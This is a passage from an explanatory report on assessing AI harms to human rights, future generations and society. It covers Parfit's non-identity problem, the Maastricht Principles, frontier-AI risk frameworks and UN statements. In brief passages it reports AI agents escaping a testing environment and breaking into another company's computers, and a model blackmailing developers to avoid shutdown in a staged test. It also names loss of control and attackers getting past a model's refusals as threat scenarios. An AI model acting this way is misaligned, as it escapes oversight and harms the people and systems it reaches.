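An assessor can record the facts this dispute depends on without settling it. Beside each person's risk, the assessor should list the chances of different total losses, such as at least a thousand, a million or a billion deaths. For scope, the assessor should give the number of people harmed in each outcome, not just the number exposed. The assessor should also record any common cause that would make the harms happen together, such as the escape of a single agent in example C or one faulty model used by every hospital in a health service. Developers will often be unable to estimate the chances well, but they can usually find out whether many people depend on the same component.

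## Whether future generations can count as affected persons

Counting the people harmed in each outcome is harder when some have not been born. Many of the people who will live with the effects of AI in 2090 are children now, and an assessor can treat them like anyone else because they already hold rights. A smaller group has yet to be born but will exist whatever a developer decides, such as the babies of women who are pregnant when a model is released. Nearly everyone alive in the 22nd century will belong to a third group, whose existence depends on what people do now.

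A welfare office's decisions could affect a living child, an unborn child and a child not yet conceived. Suppose the office wrongly refuses support to a pregnant woman with a four-year-old. The four-year-old may still feel the effects at sixty, and the baby will be born into the same poverty. But if the refusal makes the woman wait two years before having another child, that child would never have existed without the refusal.

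### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit made cases like the last one famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called the puzzle they raise the non-identity problem. Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so if parents had waited another month to conceive, they would have had a different child. In one of Parfit's examples, a community chooses an energy policy that makes people richer for a century but leaves nuclear waste underground. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people.

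By then, the choice of policy had changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, so none of the victims would have existed under the safer policy. Their lives were short but worth living, so the community did not make them worse off. If an act can be wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, burying the waste wronged nobody. Parfit thought there was still a serious objection to the choice, but that it could not rest on making particular people worse off.

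A general-purpose model with millions of users would also change who is born, because it affects when people finish work and whom they meet. If the model contributed to an attack in 2070, its developer could say that many of the younger victims would not have been born without it. But the owner of a factory that leaves lead in a town's soil could say the same about the children it poisons, and few people would accept that as a defence.

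Parfit's puzzle is easier to answer in a rights assessment than in a calculation of welfare, because an act can infringe a person's rights without making that person worse off overall. A man born into slavery might never have existed if his parents had been free, since a slave owner brought them together. His life may be worth living, but his owner still violates his right not to be a slave. The victims of the earthquake also had a right to life, whatever caused them to be born.

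Some definitions assessors use fit this answer badly. The UN guide defines an impact as a loss of someone's ability to enjoy their rights, which suggests comparing their situation with how they would otherwise have fared. Reversibility raises a similar problem, because a person born forty years after a loss of control has no earlier situation to return to. The assessor could instead compare that person's situation with what the right guarantees. Having no say in how one is governed falls short of that standard, even for someone who never had a say.

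### People who never exist

This answer requires a person who exists and holds a right. If humanity died out in 2050, nobody would be born in 2080 who could suffer from it.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons to think extinction wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, argues that only the last two count, because people who never exist cannot have complaints and the loss of civilisation is not a complaint that belongs to anyone.

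In the worst version of example C, eight billion people would die, so those two reasons are enough to condemn a reckless developer. The view matters more when comparing extinction with a catastrophe that some people survive. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone, and thought that the greater difference was between the two wars. If only harm to living people counts, the war that kills everyone is about 1% worse than the other, because it kills another 80 million people. If everyone freely chose to have no children and died peacefully in old age, Finneron-Burns's two reasons would give little ground for objecting.

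In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge the exclusion of people who never exist. They reconstruct Finneron-Burns's argument as follows. To wrong someone is to fail to take their interests into account. If people follow a principle that allows them not to create a particular person, that person never exists and bears no burden, so they owe nobody a justification.

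One way to resist this is to treat non-existence as equal to a life that is neither good nor bad, so that anyone who misses out on a good life is worse off. But almost everything people do affects who is born, so almost every act would then wrong somebody. Beard and Kaczmarek prefer a distinction from Parfit's posthumous 2017 paper, that a life can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. Creating someone whose life has a value of 8 to them gives them 8, but if nobody creates them, they do not get zero, because there is no one to get anything. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that failing to provide such a benefit can still wrong someone, even though it leaves nobody worse off.

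The best support for counting possible people comes from cases where a person's life would be very bad. Most people think a couple has a reason not to conceive a child who would live only in agony. That reason comes from the child's interests, even though the child will never exist if the couple acts on it. If a possible person's suffering counts in this way, contractualists have to explain why a possible person's happiness does not.

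Frick, who defended the ex ante view of risk, thinks saving people's lives is different from enabling their descendants to exist, and appeals to road safety. Governments count the lives that safer roads save but ignore the descendants those people will have. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that officials ignore these descendants because so little is known about what their lives will be like. When a policy such as genetic screening aims to improve future people's lives, officials do count its effects on them.

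This reply allows for claims by people who never exist, but Beard and Kaczmarek accept that a contractualist may still reject such claims, and they allow living people's claims to take priority. Their argument is about benefits and does not establish a human right to be born, which would be hard to reconcile with everyone's freedom not to have children. An assessor therefore has good reason to treat extinction as a loss beyond the deaths it causes, but much weaker reason to list the people who would never exist as victims of an infringement. Frick explains that further loss by what extinction would mean for humanity as a whole, which is closer to Smuha's idea of societal harm.

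### Rights held by future people, or duties concerning them

Legal texts sometimes give future generations rights and sometimes only give living people duties concerning them. This matters because a representative can complain on behalf of someone who holds a right, while a duty may have nobody to enforce it.

*Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) makes the boldest claim, that future generations are "legally entitled to human rights", both individual and collective. Its argument is that no human rights treaty limits those rights to people alive now. The principles, which a group of experts adopted in February 2023, do not bind any state. The 58 listed endorsers, including many current and former UN experts, endorsed them in a personal capacity. Maastricht University describes the text as an expert opinion.

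Liebenberg and colleagues say they are both clarifying and developing existing law, so a reader cannot always tell which a given principle does. The sources for each principle are in a separate work of about 250 pages, *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025). A treaty does not necessarily include the unborn just because it does not exclude them.

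Under the principles, a state violates the rights of future generations if it develops or uses AI systems that threaten the full enjoyment of those rights, or if it fails to protect future people from biological risks. States should require companies to assess how their decisions affect future generations. Anyone who wants to carry out a dangerous activity has the burden of proof, which grows with the scale, scope and irreversibility of the threat.

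Liebenberg and colleagues also class it as discrimination to give future lives less value than present ones, including by discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a million deaths a century from now count for about as much as 52,000 deaths today. An assessor who followed the principles would record a million deaths, but could presumably still consider how likely they were.

Even this text may not cover people who would never be born because of extinction, since Liebenberg and colleagues define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". They define victims as future people who face a "substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk" of a violation. It is unclear whether a 0.6% yearly chance of an attack counts as substantial.

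Governments have been more cautious. In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), they promise to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations but do not say that these generations hold rights. The declaration is a political commitment annexed to the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which states adopted without a vote that September. The declaration's wording became softer during the negotiations. The *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), from March, referred to "our obligations to future generations". By the *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), this had become "our pledge", which stayed in the final text.

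The pledge does include some commitments that are useful to assessors. Governments promise to reduce the risks of emerging technologies, promote evidence-based impact assessments, and develop better ways to anticipate risks. They will review their progress during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, ruled on challenges to the country's climate law in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), often called the Neubauer ruling. The court held that people not yet born do not hold fundamental rights. The state still has a duty to protect them, but this duty is "solely objective", which means that unborn people have no right to enforce it.

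The complainants in Germany won on the basis of their own rights. The law allowed such high emissions until 2030 that the country would have needed drastic cuts afterwards, which could have restricted almost every freedom the complainants had. The court gave legislators until the end of 2022 to set rules for the later period. It did not find that Germany had violated its duty to protect life.

Parts of this reasoning could help people who are young today. The judges held that a future harm can affect someone's rights now, at least if nobody can reverse events once they have begun. They also did not require a complainant to suffer more than everyone else, a condition that the individual women in the Swiss climate case in Strasbourg did not meet. A fifteen-year-old in Germany could argue that a permanent loss of control over AI would take away their freedom as an adult, and that the government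 must act while it still can. But the judges could rely on estimates, however imprecise, of how much more carbon dioxide Germany could emit, and nobody can make a similar estimate of how many more AI systems a country can release before it loses control of one.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice described present generations as "trustees of humanity" who should preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. Governments need to consider the interests of future generations in carrying out their existing legal obligations. But fairness between generations only guides how those obligations are interpreted and does not create a separate one under the climate treaties. *What the ICJ's historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (2025) reads the opinion the same way and says the principle might influence later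 negotiations.

The opinion is not binding, and the judges did not declare that future people hold rights. They described the risk to the climate as "indisputably established", so a lawyer extending their reasoning to AI would first have to prove that AI poses a danger. A developer can still assess effects on future people without settling whether they hold rights, because a duty to protect them is reason enough to find out what might happen to them.

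### Future people in AI assessments

In the Turing Institute's proposal to the Council of Europe, Leslie and colleagues asked assessors about effects on rights-holders or their progeny, and included a band for effects beyond 60 years. In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe asks assessors whether a system's cumulative effects on "future affected persons" could widen the harm beyond what they have already found.

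The newer phrase is less clear than "progeny", which at least made it plain that the question was about descendants. A future affected person could be someone alive today who applies for income support in 2035, or someone born in 2090. The welfare office could therefore answer by describing next year's applicants without considering people not yet born. The developers in examples B and C could avoid the ambiguity by addressing people alive today and people not yet born separately.

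| Group | Example B: weapons uplift | Example C: loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Children alive today | Death, lasting illness or the loss of parents | Most of their lives under institutions that people no longer control |
| People already conceived | Injury before birth, or birth into a society with damaged hospitals | The same loss, with no memory of life before it |
| People conceived later | Attacks in later decades, or a disease that keeps circulating | Birth into a society that nobody can vote to change |
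| People who would never exist | Descendants whom the dead would have had | After extinction, everyone who would otherwise have been born |

In example B, the row on people conceived later could change the developer's decision. If the developer runs the model only on its own computers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model when it discovers the danger, but it cannot get back copies that people have downloaded. If the yearly chances of a successful attack stayed the same for 60 years, the chance of at least one would be about 30% with the model and 11% without it. Defences and attackers would change over that time, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, a developer that considers only the first year would miss most of the difference between the two ways of releasing the model.

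In example C, the developer should record how long the loss of control could last and whether later generations could undo it. A loss that lasted ten years would mainly affect people alive today. If the loss were permanent, then after roughly 60 years, at about 130 million births a year, it would have affected as many people born later as are alive now, and the number would keep growing. The top band in the Turing proposal would not distinguish a loss of 61 years from a permanent one. An engineer could make the entry more useful by listing the powers that people could not easily take back from the system, such as control of a power grid after the staff who ran it have retired.

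The last row should stay in words so that readers can consider the loss of future lives without adding it to the other losses. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another thousand years, with as many births each year as now, extinction would prevent 130 billion lives. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 130,000 lives, in addition to the expected deaths of living people. If humanity would have lasted a million years, the expected loss would be 130 million. The total depends almost entirely on a guess about how long humanity would have survived, and AlgorithmWatch's objection to rankings that bury present harms fully applies.

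### Who could speak for the unborn

An assessor cannot consult people who do not yet exist. The Council of Europe advises teams to consider including the views of those who have particularly little influence over a system's design and use. People not yet born have no influence, but the Council's examples are marginalised and under-represented groups, and it does not suggest who could speak for future generations.

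Liebenberg and colleagues suggest representing future generations through guardians, ombudspersons, commissioners and reserved seats in parliament. They also want governments to give special weight to the views of children and young people, who are closest in time to those generations. In example C, children would take a longer view than most company boards, but their interests can still differ from those of future generations. A teenager with a serious illness might reasonably want faster AI research than someone born in 2150 would have chosen.

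One working model is Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, a post created by the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The commissioner's duties include acting as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how they take account of the long term, and makes recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has good reason not to or chooses another way to meet the same aim. It must publish its response, but the commissioner cannot overturn its decision.

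The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The First Minister cited both the cost and the environmental effect, so the case does not show how much her opposition mattered. Still, it shows that an official can argue for future people in a real dispute without knowing who they will be. The non-identity problem does not prevent this, because the commissioner protects whoever turns out to exist.

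The Welsh commissioner could review a public body that used an AI system to decide on benefits, but has no such power over the private developers in examples B and C. A commissioner for frontier AI would need access to confidential test results and would need to employ staff who could understand them. The developer in example B would then have to explain in writing why it wanted to release a model it could never withdraw.

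Such a commissioner would still have to guess what future people want. They might be grateful for medicines that faster AI development produced, or angry about the risks their ancestors took to get them. The guess is easier when the hazard is a permanent loss of control, because people with almost any values would want to be able to correct their ancestors' mistakes. But future people could not dismiss a commissioner who misjudged their interests, so the commissioner should publish the reasons for each recommendation and let living people challenge them.

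## Attempts to add societal and existential categories

Most assessment forms have no obvious place for future generations, the risk of human extinction, or institutions that no single person owns. Since 2022, researchers, legislators and standards bodies have tried several ways to include them. Some add a heading such as "society" to an otherwise unchanged form, leaving the assessor to work out what to write under it. Others change the unit of assessment, so that the assessor looks for something other than a decision that infringes a person's right.

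### A higher level of impact

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. While NIST was drafting it, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) proposed additions to cover the worst outcomes in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They borrowed a five-level scale from NIST's guide to information security risks, which rates harm to an organisation, individuals, other organisations or "the Nation", and changed "the Nation" to "the Nation or society as a whole".

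On its own, this change only adds a heading, because none of the scale's examples of a "high" effect describes severe harm to a society. An effect is "high" if it is severe or catastrophic, and the examples are an organisation that can no longer do its main work, major damage to its property, a major financial loss, and death or life-threatening injury. Like the Turing Institute's scale, this one also stops too early, because a single death is already "high" and the only level above it is for multiple severe effects.

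The more useful addition is a list of features that could make a system catastrophic for society. It includes failures that disrupt several essential services at once, bias that affects a large share of the population, harmful uses very different from the intended one, and badly specified goals. A developer can look for these features without knowing who the victims would be. The model in example B would qualify because people could misuse it in many ways. Barrett and colleagues also tell assessors not to ignore a scenario just because they cannot yet measure its probability or consequences.

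Such a feature can also help with ordinary rights harms, such as widespread bias. Suppose 200 cities buy the welfare office's system, and in each city it wrongly denies support to 400 people a year. Each city's assessor would record 400 denials, although one fault in the system causes 80,000. An assessor who counted by fault instead of by city would see all 80,000 and know that the vendor could correct the fault for every city at once. The same method works for a flaw that lets attackers get past a model's refusals in every product built on it.

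The document's guidance on human rights is in a separate part and is poorly connected to this list. For the right to life, the guidance suggests asking how a system's "algorithmic decisions" could affect that right. The developer in example B could truthfully answer that its model makes no decisions about anyone's life. The developer would find the attack in the list of catastrophic features, but nothing there would lead it to ask who owes the victims protection.

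Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) kept the scale in a later version for general-purpose models, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, and put widespread bias on the same list as weapons, damage to democracy and loss of control. They also suggest that developers estimate the number of possible deaths after rating an impact, because this can reveal that one scenario is many times worse than another. That would largely fix the top of the scale, but it is optional. A profile for AI agents followed in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), it treats methods designed around models as inadequate for systems that make decisions independently, like the agent in example C.

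### The EU's list of risk types

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. From these it compiles a list and keeps the risks that count as systemic. It must also assess four risks in every case. These are loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

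Examples B and C are therefore always on the list. Discrimination and privacy are on it only if the risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. CDT objected to this condition in a draft from March 2025, because a widely used model can spread an old kind of harm much further.

The drafters answered that other laws deal better with these risks. They had some support in the Act, whose definition of systemic risk refers to high-impact capabilities. CDT replied that the other laws leave gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The draft had put rights in an optional appendix, but the final version requires developers to consider them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects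 developers to identify risks to rights as well as the specified four. However, a developer can still drop a rights risk that does not meet the condition.

Under the code, developers assess the four specified risks by capability. They must define measurable tiers of what a model can do, including at least one that their model has not reached, and describe the protection each tier would need. For a rights risk, they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The code therefore changes the unit of assessment for weapons and loss of control, while "fundamental rights" remains closer to a broad category without a fixed unit.

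### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to a catastrophe, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control.

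An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final statute sets it at more than 50, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the number as "50 or more". The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and focuses on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

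The unit here is an incident, so the assessor does not have to name a victim or a right. Both examples fit easily, but some serious harms do not. Thirty separate attacks that each killed 40 people would cause 1,200 deaths, but none would reach the threshold. A permanent loss of control that killed nobody and damaged no property would not count either, even though people would lose the power to govern themselves.

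Measuring damage in dollars also favours people with expensive property. If nobody was hurt, an incident that destroyed 2,501 homes worth $400,000 each would count, while one that destroyed 99,000 homes worth $10,000 each would not. A rights assessor would probably consider the loss of 99,000 homes far worse. These gaps would be more serious in a ranking than in SB 53, where the threshold only determines which dangers the developer has to plan for.

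### Labels for federal agencies and an international standard

In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, which gave federal agencies two labels for the AI they use. A system was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on a specific person or organisation. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure, regardless of who was harmed. A system could have both labels.

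Only the rights label required an effect on a specific person or organisation. Agencies also had extra duties for rights-impacting systems, including looking for discrimination and reducing it. In April 2025 the office replaced both labels with "high-impact AI" in memorandum M-25-21. A single label prevents a system from falling between two categories, but the merger also removed the separate list of rights duties. Agencies must still offer appeals. Neither version would cover example B, because the dangerous user is a private group, not a federal agency.

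ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals and societies. It has an advantage over Article 27 in covering foreseeable applications as well as intended ones, so an assessor could include the attackers in example B. However, the standard mainly adds "societies" as a heading, because an organisation that follows it has to decide for itself what counts as harm to a society and how to measure it.

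### Thirteen categories of systemic risk

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the large-scale risks described in 86 documents, selected from 1,781, into 13 categories. Its single alphabetical list includes "control", "warfare", "discrimination" and "fundamental rights", as well as categories for the economy, the environment and harm to animals. The paper reports the risks found in the literature without judging whether they are plausible.

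The categories overlap because they are of different kinds. Discrimination is a harm, weak governance is a cause, and irreversibility is a property that many harms can have. The attack in example B would belong under warfare, security and fundamental rights, so an assessor who scored each category and added the scores would count the same deaths three times. The list works better as a final check for kinds of harm the team has overlooked.

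Hacker and colleagues instead sort systemic risks by how AI systems connect with one another and with institutions. One widely used model can fail everywhere at once, as in the 200 cities. Several models can fail together because their developers trained them on similar data, so switching vendors might help a city less than it hoped. AI can also create feedback loops on a large platform, or weaken an institution that builds it into important decisions. This approach does change the unit of assessment, because the assessor has to examine connections that no single system's form would include. It also makes the assessment harder, since a city does not know what data its vendor's competitors used.

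### From hazard to harm

Causal pathway modelling changes the unit of analysis most. An analyst starts with a hazard and writes down, step by step, how it could lead to harm. Chin (2025) does this for six risks in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. For weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. In a more detailed biological scenario, attackers use an AI design tool to design, produce and release a disease agent. A developer could intervene early by limiting the tool's capabilities, and a health ministry could intervene late by limiting the pandemic.

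The EU code similarly requires developers who follow it to model the pathways by which each systemic risk could materialise. Modelling these pathways is less informative when nobody knows the steps. Chin points out that arguments for a sudden AI takeover rarely describe a physical route to catastrophe, and uses a fictional scenario to supply one. The steps are more familiar in a gradual loss of control, where companies replace workers with AI until people can no longer earn a living and lose their autonomy. Few people would want to intervene at the start of that pathway, because the hazard is AI that does useful work.

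Chin does not estimate how likely or severe any outcome is. The pathways can also leave out victims. Chin classifies the effects of weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved in the activity, unlike environmental damage, which reaches outsiders. This is hard to accept when the weapon is a contagious disease. A rights assessor would be less likely to make this mistake, because a rights impact assessment requires listing the people affected.

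### A combined record for example B

A developer could put the pathway and the rights entries in one record. The table does this for example B with invented figures that continue the earlier ones. The probabilities are for the model without the safeguard.

| Field | Entry | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model can help untrained people past several hard steps in making a biological weapon | Whether testers drew out everything the model can do |
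| Causal pathway | A group gets past the model's refusals, makes a plan with its help, obtains materials, produces the agent and releases it | How often groups would fail at steps where the model is no help |
| Probability range | The model adds about 0.4% to the yearly chance of a successful attack, with a range from 0.025% to 2.5% | How many such groups exist |
| Scale of loss | If an attack succeeds: a 70% chance of fewer than 1,000 deaths, 25% of 1,000 to 100,000, and 5% of more; at worst, hospitals stop working | How far the disease would spread |
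| Rights engaged | Life and health of anyone within reach; privacy, free expression and equal treatment of users | Who the victims would be |
| Duty-bearer | A named executive approves the release; a named public authority receives the test results | Whether a court would hold the state responsible before an attack |
| Safeguard | A filter checks five million conversations a day, and staff review those it flags; it stops three in four testers | Whether real attackers would do better than testers |
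| Safeguard's effect on rights | Staff read 500 innocent conversations a day, and some users wrongly lose their accounts; users can appeal | How many people stop asking lawful questions |

The central probability assumes that twenty groups try each year and that the model adds 2 in 10,000 to each one's chance of success. The low figure assumes five groups and an added chance of 0.5 in 10,000, and the high figure assumes fifty groups and 5 in 10,000. Better tests can reduce only the uncertainty about the model's effect. Even if they established that the model adds exactly 2 in 10,000, the range would still run from about 0.1% to 1%, because the developer does not know how many groups there are. A police force or intelligence agency might have a better idea, which is a practical reason to name a public authority in the record.

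The rights entries cover effects on users, whom a pathway model would include only as possible attackers. Suppose the developer checks the filter's 500 daily mistakes and finds that 300 come from the one million conversations in which people write in a second language, and 200 from the other four million. Innocent conversations are then six times as likely to be read when people write in a second language.

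The record is most useful when the developer has to choose between safeguards. The current filter lowers the added yearly chance of an attack from 0.4% to 0.1%, if real attackers do no better than the testers. Suppose a stricter setting would lower it to 0.08%, but staff would read about 1.8 million innocent conversations a year instead of 180,000. If the average death tolls in the three bands are 100, 20,000 and one million, a successful attack would kill about 55,000 people on average. The stricter setting would then save about 11 more lives a year on average, though across the full probability range the figure could be from less than one to about 70.

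Human rights law generally allows a restriction on privacy only if it is necessary and proportionate, so a lawyer would ask whether a less intrusive measure would work as well. For example, the developer could keep the current filter and give detailed answers on the most dangerous topics only to vetted researchers. The EU code encourages this kind of precision to reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful medical work. But vetting would also affect rights, because it could exclude capable scientists whose universities the developer does not recognise.

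If the developer later let people download the model, it would also have to reconsider the whole record. Its staff would no longer read anyone's conversations, so an assessor who looked only at users' privacy would record an improvement. But attackers could run their own copies without the filter, and the added yearly chance of an attack would return to at least 0.4%.

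## How UN human rights bodies have described the risks of generative and frontier AI

The developer in example B could fill in the entry on rights because it already had an attack in mind. The UN human rights office usually starts instead from a list of rights and looks for ways AI could harm them. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, heads the office, which wrote the guide to the UN Guiding Principles. Until the summer of 2026, the office wrote about AI mainly in terms of discrimination, surveillance and corporate power. In September 2026, Türk warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

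### Ten rights

The office's B-Tech Project applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Its *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* sorts the risks of AI that produces text, images and other content under ten rights. It covers harms that are "currently being observed" or that the project expected soon. Because every heading is a right, there is no heading for weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. An assessor could record the deaths in example B as harm to people's lives and bodies, but only if they had already thought of the attack.

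The B-Tech project places cyberattacks under the right to property. That fits the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents got into a company's computers and nobody was hurt, but it fits an attack on a hospital less well. If criminals use a model to write software that locks the hospital's records, a patient whose operation is delayed may die, yet the property heading draws attention to the data and the ransom. The assessor can list the same attack under several rights, but needs to know that it could cause deaths.

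Restricting the list to harms that people have seen or soon expect keeps out fanciful disasters, but it also means that assessors update the list in response to events. In June 2026, an assessor could reasonably have left out an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, but by August it plainly belonged on the list. This delay is acceptable for harms that start small, but not for a hazard that could kill a million people the first time it occurs.

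An official at the office says in UNRIC's *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world* that the implications of generative AI depend on the tool, the sector and the context, such as the state of a country's rule of law. The welfare office's applicants are much safer where courts work well, but courts would do less to protect people from a contagious disease that began in another country.

### Bans and drug trials

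The UN human rights office wanted some uses of AI to stop long before anyone there spoke of existential risk. According to Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*, a 2021 report by the office found that states and businesses were rushing to deploy AI without proper due diligence. The office wanted a use to stop if an assessment showed that it was incompatible with human rights and nobody could meaningfully reduce the harm.

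Türk later wrote an open letter to the EU while legislators were debating the AI Act. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights highlights issues with AI Act* shows that he wanted the EU to judge risk by actual or foreseeable harm to rights, and objected to a test that was "exclusively technical or safety-oriented". He also opposed a proposal to let companies decide for themselves that their systems were not high-risk, a kind of self-assessment that safety researchers also distrust.

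In an interview with UN News at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Türk named inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest risks of AI (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). He wanted companies to carry out human rights impact assessments when they design, launch and market AI tools, and compared this to the long testing of new medicines.

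The comparison fits the welfare office well. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 volunteers has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one case, and the office can look for wrongful refusals in the same way. A trial like this would not determine the risk in example B, because that risk depends on who uses the model.

Türk also compared AI to Frankenstein's monster, which its maker no longer controls. His example was hate speech against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar, where people wrote the messages and companies failed to contain the effects of their products. This differs from example C, in which a system resists being switched off. He came closer to example C at the end of the interview, when he worried about wars that humans no longer control.

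### The June report

The office published its most detailed account of states' duties on 18 June 2026, in a report to the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states. The Council had requested the report in a 2025 resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, which it adopted without a vote.

García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the office treats due diligence as a legal obligation of states, whereas most earlier UN work treated it as a procedure for companies. The office traces this duty to two old disputes between states. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, Canada was held responsible for fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but held Albania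 responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning.

The second case is a useful precedent for example B because Albania's responsibility did not depend on whether it had created the danger or knew which sailors would die. A government that knew a model gave serious help to weapon makers would be in a similar position. One difference is that the mines, like the toxic waste in the Italian case, certainly existed.

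The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) says the report recommends that states assess AI throughout its life, with assessments able to detect "systemic, group-based, and cumulative harms". Harm can accumulate, for example, when ten automated systems each make a decision about the same person every year, on matters such as benefits, housing, credit and school places. If each system is wrong in 2% of cases, independently of the others, that person has an 18% chance of at least one wrong decision a year, but assessing each system separately would show only a 2% error rate.

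This, like the concept of group-based harms, helps with harms that build up from many small ones. The attack in example B could count as systemic if it overwhelmed hospitals, but it is a single event, so an assessor looking for an accumulation of errors would miss it. The office does recognise that several AI agents acting together are hard to understand and predict. OpenAI's agents began their joint attack on Hugging Face about three weeks after the report came out.

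The report's strongest recommendation is precautionary. If states cannot effectively reduce a system's risks, the office says they should not deploy it, or should prohibit that use. The areas it names are law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare and the military. A government could therefore have to abandon the welfare office's system, but the list does not cover the general-purpose model in example B. But CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* notes that states must also regulate private developers, so a lawyer could try to extend the same reasoning to those developers.

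García Salamanca reads the report as making states responsible for risks that they "know or ought to know" from the scientific literature, and as requiring them, in effect, to show that a deployment is safe. Under the extension, a government that applied this burden of proof strictly would have to block the model in example B unless it accepted tests and arguments in place of a safety record, because no such record could rule out a rare catastrophe. García Salamanca also points out that the office proposes no binding mechanism against states that are unwilling or unable to comply.

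Other UN experts who addressed the Council that month kept to familiar harms. *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere* (Dolgoff, 2026) describes a debate with the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression about AI's effect on speech and access to information. *A call for gender responsive regulation in a new digital age* (Mullen, 2026) describes a debate on discrimination against women and girls. Neither expert had a mandate to cover every danger from AI, so these debates are weak evidence of what the experts thought about catastrophe.

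### The speech of 7 September

The Council's next session was due to run from 7 September to 9 October (UN Geneva, 2026). Türk opened it with a half-hour speech, mostly about wars, poverty, discrimination and repression, with a few minutes on AI. In *HRC 63*, Türk (2026) said he shared the fear of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He gave two signs that an AI is too powerful: it escapes its testing environment, or it blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment in July, and Anthropic had reported blackmail in a staged test in 2025. Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, adds that Anthropic, Meta and other companies had reported incidents similar to OpenAI's.

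Türk called for agreed "red lines", independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) describes these red lines as things AI should never be permitted to do. Türk also demanded "cast-iron guarantees" about AI's safety and security (quoted in Raja, *UN*, 2026). No engineer could honestly give such a guarantee, because tests can show at most that a disaster is unlikely.

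Turk did not explain how AI might destroy humanity. His spokeswoman told reporters that failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. She cited the Hugging Face incident as a sign that AI's abilities were advancing faster than the safeguards. The office still relied on observed harm, as it had before, but it reasoned from a new kind of incident to a much worse one. That inference is contested, and the spokeswoman's examples fall well short of extinction.

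In the same speech, Türk said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and he joined calls to prohibit weapons that kill without human involvement. An assessor could identify the three people who died, the state that launched the drones, and the right at stake, which was the right to life. In the passage on existential risk, by contrast, Türk identified those affected only as "humanity" and named no particular use or right.

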